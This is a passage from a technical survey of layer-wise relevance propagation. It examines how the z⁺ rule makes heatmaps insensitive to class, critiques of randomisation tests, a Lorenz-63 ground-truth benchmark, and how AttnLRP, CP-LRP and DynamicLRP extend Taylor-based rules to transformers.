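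To investigate this, Sixt and Landgraf trained their own relation network, which reached 93.47% accuracy on the standard questions, compared with 93.3% for the original. They produced 1,000 heatmaps with the z⁺ rule and compared each with two others. One explained an incorrect answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and the other kept the correct answer but used a different question. Changing the answer made no visible difference, whereas changing the question moved the relevance to other parts of the image.

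The question enters this network early. The last convolutional layer produces an 8 × 8 grid, and the network attaches a representation of the question to every pair of grid locations before the later layers process them. Locations that match the question produce different activations, and the z⁺ rule divides relevance in proportion to activations. The heatmap can therefore highlight the tiny cyan sphere without using information about which answer the network chose.

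The two findings are compatible because the heatmaps locate the object the question asks about but don't explain why the network output "sphere" instead of "cube". Sixt and Landgraf note that if someone altered the final layers so that the network output "sphere" for cubes, the heatmap would not show the change.

Their comparison is not decisive about location, because the evidence for "cube" and the evidence for "sphere" should both be on the object the question asks about. A perfect heatmap for the wrong answer might therefore highlight the same region as one for the right answer. We would still expect some differences within the object, because the features that suggest a cube differ from those that suggest a sphere.

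Arras and colleagues make a related argument about ordinary image classifiers. They are not surprised that heatmaps for different classes look similar, because most of the network detects the same features whichever class we ask about, and only the last layer combines them into separate scores. This reasonably explains some similarity, but the last layer weights those features differently for each class, and a heatmap for one class should reflect that class's weights. It is hard to see why "cat" and "spaniel" should have practically the same explanation.

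### Are randomisation tests fair?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise one of the tests behind these findings. They found that layer-wise relevance propagation does badly on this test, which randomises the upper layers, but beats gradient methods when parts of the image are hidden. To confirm this, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and measured how far the predictions of three networks fell. Several relevance propagation variants substantially outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

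Part of their explanation is that noisy heatmaps do well when SSIM is used to measure change. SSIM includes the covariance between two heatmaps, which is zero on average if their pixels vary independently. If a method produced pure noise both before and after randomisation, its heatmap would therefore appear to have changed completely, even though neither version contained any information about the network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient methods owe some of their good results to noise.

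The other part is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers trained, so it does not change everything the network responds to. A neuron with a large activation is likely to affect the output whatever random weights come after it. Suppose two groups have the same number of neurons, and every activation in one is at least ten times every activation in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a randomly weighted neuron is at most about 3%. So a patch of plain grass that produces little activation will usually stay irrelevant.

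Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When the researchers randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, much of the signal bypassed that layer, so the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. Since the network's outputs are still similar, a good heatmap should not change completely.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues still accept that changing the parameters should change the predictions and therefore the explanation, but they recommend using randomisation only to test whether it has any effect. They also acknowledge that hiding parts of an image is an imperfect test, because it makes the image less realistic and different ways of hiding a region give different results.

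The main problem with the z⁺ rule remains despite their criticism. The comparison of "cat" and "spaniel" uses a fully trained network, so it does not depend on what random weights preserve. The cosine test also keeps the trained weights, and it does not use SSIM. Some similarity between heatmaps is reasonable, but in these tests they are nearly identical.

The good results from hiding image regions are also unsurprising, because most ImageNet photographs have one main object and a heatmap that highlights strongly activated regions will often cover it. Hiding the object then lowers the score for the correct class, even if the heatmap would have been the same for any other class.

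### Using different rules in different layers

Combining rules is the most practical response to class insensitivity. In 2020, Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed using LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) reports that others have suggested this combination as a best practice for deep convolutional networks. According to Sixt and Landgraf, Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that the resulting heatmaps change with the class.

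This works because the fully connected layers mix relevance most thoroughly. Using a rule that allows negative relevance in those layers means the convolutional layers receive different relevance for each class. But once the z⁺ rule applies, convergence begins again at each location.

When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16, the heatmaps changed, but mostly because parts of the same underlying picture became brighter or darker. Sixt and Landgraf compare this to adjusting the brightness on a coarse grid. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 locations, the upper layers can adjust the brightness of 64 areas but cannot change which details are highlighted within each one. This may be enough to distinguish a cat on the left from a dog on the right, but it is unlikely to show whether the network recognised the cat by its ears or its whiskers.

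The benefit also depends on the architecture. Sixt and colleagues found that the combined rules did not solve the problem in ResNet-50. This network has a single fully connected layer, preceded by a step that averages each channel over the entire image. In the backward pass, this step sends the same vector to every location. The later convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7, so a few 3 × 3 filters can mix relevance across most of it.

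On CLEVR-XAI, mixing rules brought no improvement. Using the ε rule in the last three layers worked as well as or slightly worse than the standard deep Taylor rules, and using it in all the fully connected layers was consistently worse. We would expect this if scores on the benchmark depend mainly on finding the object in the question, which the z⁺ rule already does well. A combination that helps to separate classes may therefore look unnecessary, or even harmful, on a test that does not require separating them.

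Another approach is to subtract the heatmap for all the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. This cancels what they share and makes the small difference between them visible. Sixt and colleagues object that it does not fix the convergence that made the difference so small.

### A system with known equations

All these tests are about images, where nobody can calculate the correct scores. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, instead used the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model of a fluid heated from below. It has three variables, and exact equations describe how they change over time:

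- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The researchers trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. Its predictions explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate the true derivative of each future variable with respect to each current one without using the network.

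There is still no single correct heatmap, since the methods measure different things. Higgs and colleagues therefore built a separate reference for each type of method. The true derivative is the reference for sensitivity. Multiplying it by the current state gives a reference for gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation. Averaging the derivative along a path from a baseline gives the reference for integrated gradients and Shapley values.

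Each type of method agreed best with its own reference. The sensitivity method tested was the plain gradient, so its scores keep their sign, unlike the squared scores of sensitivity analysis. Excluding the z⁺ rule, the absolute values of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and only 0.19 to 0.33 with the others. The gradient's signed scores, which measure change, had almost no correlation with those of gradient × input and relevance propagation, which measure contribution.

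The results of relevance propagation depended on the rule used. Scores from the ε and γ rules had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input, compared with 0.68 for the z⁺ rule. When Higgs and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, these correlations fell to 0.90 and 0.50. The z⁺ rule drops negative contributions, which matter in a system where opposing influences balance each other.

The study used the z⁺ rule only in the second-to-last layer and the ε rule everywhere else, so it did not test complete deep Taylor decomposition. Applying the z⁺ rule throughout would probably have moved the scores further from gradient × input. The network's outputs can also be negative, whereas deep Taylor decomposition assumes an output where zero means the object is absent. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of the z⁺ rule than about how well the full method works on the problems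 it was designed for.

Heatmaps also agree with a matching reference partly by construction. The reference for gradient × input uses the same formula as the method, but with the true derivative in place of the network's. A good match shows that the network has learned the right derivatives, but not that multiplying them by the input is the right way to explain a forecast.

In the stable parts of the system, where small errors do not grow, the network's forecasts were more accurate but its explanations agreed less with the references. In the unstable region, the pattern reversed. A network can predict well in a stable region with the wrong derivatives, because many different derivatives lead to nearly the same forecast. A heatmap that looks physically wrong there may therefore show the network's behaviour correctly.

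## Taylor-based rules in transformers

Researchers now use relevance propagation on transformers, the networks behind most language models, and many still cite deep Taylor decomposition as its justification, although the original derivation does not work for transformers. The newer rules still linearise one small piece of the network at a time, but they mostly do not use root points.

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each token collects information from the others. The layer computes three lists for every token: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives an attention logit. The softmax function turns a token's logits zᵢ into positive weights that sum to 1:

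sᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The layer then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. Other layers apply weighted sums and activation functions to each token separately, and normalisation layers rescale a token's numbers to a standard size.

### Why the original derivation does not carry over

Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. In an ordinary layer, one factor is a weight fixed by training, so all of the product's relevance goes to the other factor. The product a·v of an attention weight and a value has a root wherever either factor is zero. As with x₁x₂, a first-order Taylor expansion at any of these roots assigns relevance to at most one factor, because at least one of the two slopes is zero there.

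Softmax has no root because its outputs are always positive. It is also curved, so its Taylor expansion has higher-order terms, which cause the same problem as they do for smooth activation functions.

Activations in a transformer can be negative, but the z⁺ rule assumes they are not. For unrestricted inputs, deep Taylor decomposition uses the w² rule. Under that rule, however, a neuron would divide its relevance among its inputs in the same proportions for every token, regardless of the token's activations.

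Normalisation makes each output depend on all the numbers in a token's list. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the list by the square root of its average squared entry, which turns (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the list leaves the result almost unchanged, so for each output, the products of each input and its slope sum to almost zero. For the first output, these products are about 0.54 and −0.54, so together they account for almost none of its value of 0.85.

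### An expansion without a root

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, propose rules for these operations and present them as part of the deep Taylor framework. They write the first-order expansion of a function around a reference point x̃ as

f(x) = Σᵢ Jᵢ·xᵢ + b̃

Here Jᵢ is the slope of f with respect to input i at x̃, and the bias term b̃ contains everything else, including the approximation error. If f(x) has relevance R, input i receives Jᵢ·xᵢ·R/f(x) and the bias term receives the rest.

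This rearranges the terms of the earlier expansion, which changes the scores. Each slope now multiplies all of xᵢ instead of the displacement xᵢ − x̃ᵢ, and the part −Jᵢ·x̃ᵢ goes to the bias term. The four roots for h₁ in the example network would then all give the same scores, 4 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, with −1 for the bias term.

For softmax and products, the rules use the actual input as the reference point. The original method would then give every input a score of zero, because the displacement is zero. In a footnote, Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is equivalent to gradient × input and say they use the Taylor perspective to highlight the bias term. Despite the name "Taylor-based", these rules do not compare the input with a state where the evidence is missing.

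### The softmax rule

The slope of sⱼ with respect to its own logit is sⱼ(1 − sⱼ), and its slope with respect to any other logit zᵢ is −sⱼsᵢ. If Rⱼ is the relevance of attention weight sⱼ, multiplying the slopes by zᵢ·Rⱼ/sⱼ and adding up over j gives the relevance of logit i:

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ·(Rᵢ − sᵢ·Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Suppose a token attends to two tokens with logits (1, 0), so the attention weights are about (0.73, 0.27), and the relevance of these weights is (1, 0). The first logit receives 1·(1 − 0.73) = 0.27, the second receives 0·(0 − 0.27) = 0, and the bias term receives the remaining 0.73.

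The logits can also receive more than the total relevance. Suppose a token attends to 1,000 tokens, one with a logit of 5 and the rest with logits of 0. The attention weight for the token with a logit of 5 is about 0.13. If that weight has all the relevance, say 1 unit, its logit receives 5·(1 − 0.13) = 4.35, and the bias term receives −3.35.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that the softmax rule is gradient × input for that layer. This is because the activations cancel, as in LRP-0.

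The rule therefore has the weaknesses of gradient × input. With logits (10, 0), the first attention weight is almost 1 and its slope is almost 0, so one unit of relevance on the weight becomes about 0.0005 on its logit. The scores also depend on where the zero point of the logits is set. Subtracting 1 from both logits in the first example leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the scores from (0.27, 0) to (0, 0.27). If such an offset comes from a bias in the keys, its effect cancels when relevance is passed further back through the network, because the rule for linear layers assigns the difference to that bias. But the offset still affects how the scores of the logits themselves are interpreted.

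### Does the softmax rule conserve relevance?

The softmax rule does not conserve relevance among the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues write that the bias term "technically violates" conservation, but they consider its relevance preserved because Bach and colleagues treated biases as extra neurons. The heatmap, however, has no entry for such a neuron. Arras and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AttnLRP, state that the rule does not conserve the overall relevance.

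Later papers often overlook this. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) states that the softmax and product rules conserve relevance locally. This is true of the product rule, apart from a small stabilising constant, but not of the softmax rule.

Earlier methods enforced conservation, for example by dividing the bias term's relevance equally among the logits. In the two-token example, each logit would get an extra 0.37. The second logit is zero, so the next step down would have to divide its new relevance by zero or by a tiny stabilising constant. AttnLRP's rule stays stable because it gives up strict conservation. In an example with the language model Llama 2-7b, AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4, while dividing the bias term's relevance among the logits produced scores between about −10¹⁵ and 10¹⁵.

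Softmax is one place where conservation fails, and according to *Revisiting LRP*, existing propagation methods also violate it by ignoring positional encodings, which mark each token's position in the sequence.

### Products and CP-LRP

At the actual input, the slopes of a·v are v and a, so multiplying each slope by its input gives a·v twice, and the bias term is −a·v. AttnLRP splits this term equally between the two factors, leaving each with half of the product. Shapley values with a baseline of zero also give each factor half. Achtibat and colleagues treat this bias term differently from the one for softmax because a product is zero when its inputs are zero, whereas softmax over N zeros returns 1/N for each. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not come from the Taylor expansion.

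An attention layer adds up many such products. AttnLRP first divides the output's relevance among the products in proportion to their size, then splits each share equally between the attention weight and the value. Suppose the output in the two-token example has a relevance of 2 and the second token's value is zero. The first product gets both units, 1 for its attention weight and 1 for its value. The softmax rule then passes 0.27 from the attention weight to its logit, so 1.27 of the 2 units continue towards the input. The same product rule divides the logit's 0.27 between the query and the key.

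An earlier method, CP-LRP, comes from *XAI for Transformers* (2022), which identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the main reasons gradient-based explanations are unreliable. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so the value receives both units and nothing passes through the softmax. This conserves relevance at the attention step and avoids the bias term. It also happens to match a real root, since expanding a·v at (a, 0) gives all the relevance to v. In that respect, CP-LRP is closer to the original Taylor argument than AttnLRP is.

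The disadvantage is that queries and keys receive no relevance through the attention weights. If a pronoun attends to a name, CP-LRP can show what information passed from the name to the pronoun, but not why the pronoun attended to that name.

### Normalisation and activation functions

For normalisation, Achtibat and colleagues do expand at a root, the point where all inputs are zero. There, each output has a nonzero slope only with respect to its corresponding input, so that input gets all the output's relevance. Treating the divisor as a constant, as CP-LRP does, gives the same rule.

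This expansion is a very poor approximation. Normalisation layers add a small constant, often 10⁻⁶, to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, the slope at the origin is at least 1,000, whereas the actual ratio of output to input in the (3, 4) example is about 0.28. The size of the slope does not affect the rule, because only one input receives relevance. The expansion provides a formal reason for ignoring the other inputs, but it does not show that ignoring them is accurate.

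Transformers often use smooth activation functions such as GELU, a rounded variant of ReLU. Each has one input and one output, so AttnLRP passes all the relevance from the output to the input.

These rules are equivalent to gradient × input with a few slopes changed, except for the small constant in the ε rule for linear layers. The softmax slopes stay the same. Products get half their usual slope, normalisation treats its divisor as constant, and an activation function's slope becomes its output divided by its input. Arras and colleagues use this to simplify the code. They write a product as half of itself plus a copy of that half treated as constant, which leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. An ordinary gradient routine can then compute AttnLRP, and in their tests it ran between 1.5 and 2 times as fast as the original software.

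*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a similar implementation for forecasting models. It averages the absolute relevance of each input and uses the result in place of the average squared derivative. This merges the two questions about "car" again, because it measures sensitivity with a method designed to divide up a prediction. The scores depend on both the size of the inputs and the slopes, so the substitution is risky if the inputs have different scales.

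### What remains of deep Taylor decomposition

| | Deep Taylor decomposition (2015) | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the slopes come from | a root | the actual activations, or zero for normalisation |
| What multiplies the slopes | input minus root | the input |
| Role of the input domain | guides the search for a root | none |
| Negative scores | excluded by the w², z⁺ and z^B rules | allowed |
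| Part assigned to no input | none, if no bias is positive | the bias terms of softmax and linear layers |

Like deep Taylor decomposition, AttnLRP uses a local Taylor expansion, redistributes relevance one layer at a time, and assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation multiplied by a constant. It drops the root search, the domain constraints and the positivity requirement.

Losing positivity is probably an improvement, because signed scores can show when a word such as "not" counts against a prediction. The proof that z⁺ heatmaps become insensitive to the class also no longer applies, since it assumes there are no negative entries. Losing the root is a bigger problem for interpretation, because a score no longer describes the difference between the input and a state without the evidence.

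Root points still appear in descriptions of newer methods. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) names two main design choices in the deep Taylor framework: the root point and the handling of the bias term. The paper's method separates the contributions of cameras, radar and lidar (laser-based distance sensors) in driving systems. It records each activation function's ratio of output to input, then keeps these ratios fixed while it passes each sensor's signal through the network. This linearises the network exactly for the recorded input without searching for a root point.

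### How well the rules work

Achtibat and colleagues tested their rules by removing tokens or image patches in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. Their score is the area between the two resulting curves, and a larger area is better. They also measured how often the token with the highest relevance was part of the correct answer to a question about a text.

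| Method | ViT-B-16, images | Llama 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, correct top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.18 | 56% |
| CP-LRP, ε rule | 2.53 | 7.85 | 50% |
| CP-LRP, γ rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 | 96% |

For the image model, almost all the improvement over the original CP-LRP came from using the γ rule in the linear and convolutional layers, not from the attention rules. The γ rule's parameter needs tuning for each model. The attention rules mattered more in the language models, especially Mixtral, which has extra softmax and product operations that select which parts of the network to use.

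Arras and colleagues ran a different test on 29,000 real sentences in which a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the difference between the model's scores for the two forms. A good heatmap should highlight the subject, because the subject determines the form of the verb. The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens in the heatmap was part of the subject.

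| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not available | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| CP-LRP | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Gradient (size only) | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit traces the contributions of attention layers back to the tokens and, like CP-LRP, treats attention weights as constants. It was best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP was best on Llama and tied with the plain gradient on BERT-base. The same methods were best on the larger versions of GPT-2 and Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differed so much between model families.

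AttnLRP is a modified version of gradient × input, so comparing these two methods is the most informative. On Llama, changing a few slopes raised the result from 36.5% to 88.4%. This is good evidence that the modifications help, but it does not confirm the Taylor argument for them. CP-LRP treats attention differently and did better than AttnLRP on GPT-2.

### The order of multiplication

The product rule can give different scores for the same function, depending on the order in which the network multiplies the inputs. You et al. show this with x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the rule gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which it then splits equally, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃), the scores are (12, 6, 6). AttnLRP therefore lacks implementation invariance even without ReLU neurons.

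Setting any one input to zero changes the output by 24, so nothing in the function justifies a higher score for x₁ or x₃. If the network multiplied all three factors in one step, AttnLRP's product rule would give each input a score of 8. The scores are unequal because the rule is applied to two factors at a time.

Standard attention applies a softmax between its two matrix products, which prevents regrouping them. You et al. therefore removed the softmax and trained a small network on handwritten digits. They then computed its attention with each of the two groupings, using the same weights. The two versions made identical predictions, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both.

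They also compared the methods with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and measures the change in the output. The comparison used BERT on two movie review datasets, SST and IMDB. The removal score below is the result for removing the least relevant tokens first minus the result for removing the most relevant first, so higher is better.

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal score |
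|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. When they replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in selected layers, agreement with leave-one-out improved most for the middle and later layers. They argue that the softmax rule fails because a local slope cannot predict the effect of removing a token. For example, with logits (5, 5) and relevance (0.5, 0.5) on the attention weights, the rule gives both logits a score of zero, even though setting the first logit to zero would reduce its attention weight from 0.5 to less than 0.01.

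The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does on SST, but the difference on IMDB is only 0.01, and AttnLRP has the better removal score on SST. CP-LRP also changes how relevance is divided at the product, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the softmax rule. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. On IMDB, its removal score is less than half that of either propagation method, perhaps because removing one word from a long review often has little effect when other words carry the same information.

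### Automation and a multimodal application

Most software for relevance propagation needs separate code for each type of network module. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead define rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their system, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that a neural network library keeps for computing gradients. This record lacks some numbers that relevance propagation needs. For example, the library does not store the values added in a sum, because the sum's gradient does not depend on them. When a step needs missing numbers, DynamicLRP postpones it until it reaches a stored value further down, recomputes the numbers from that value and then completes the step.

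The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound. This shows that the software can process these models, but not that the heatmaps are correct. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP used settings similar to AttnLRP's, skipped the softmax and got the same removal score, 1.46. It processed 9.74 images per second, compared with 6.02 for AttnLRP, but needed more memory.

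DynamicLRP changes the implementation more than the theory. Lee and Millan Arias cite deep Taylor decomposition as a foundation and derive the ε rule by expanding a linear layer at zero, which is a root only if the layer has no bias. They also describe relevance as conserved at every operation, but AttnLRP's softmax rule does not conserve it. For addition, they suggest dividing relevance in proportion to absolute values, the same-sign split that Bach and colleagues considered unrealistic for many classification problems. Because DynamicLRP works with basic operations, its scores can also depend on how a programmer wrote a product, which is the grouping problem.

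*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses relevance to change a model's answers rather than just explain them. It targets models that answer questions about images or sound but sometimes describe things that are not there. At each step of the answer, the method computes AttnLRP scores and adjusts the keys and values to give image or sound tokens more relevance, with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, average accuracy on questions about whether an object is in a photograph rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. When the model wrote captions, the share of sentences mentioning a nonexistent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present.

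The researchers argue that the method can only move relevance between tokens, not change the total, because relevance propagation conserves relevance. But changing the keys changes the attention logits, and with them the amount that the softmax rule assigns to its bias term. A larger share for the image could therefore come partly from a change in the total, not only from a transfer away from the text. The accuracy gains don't depend on this argument because they were measured on the model's answers.
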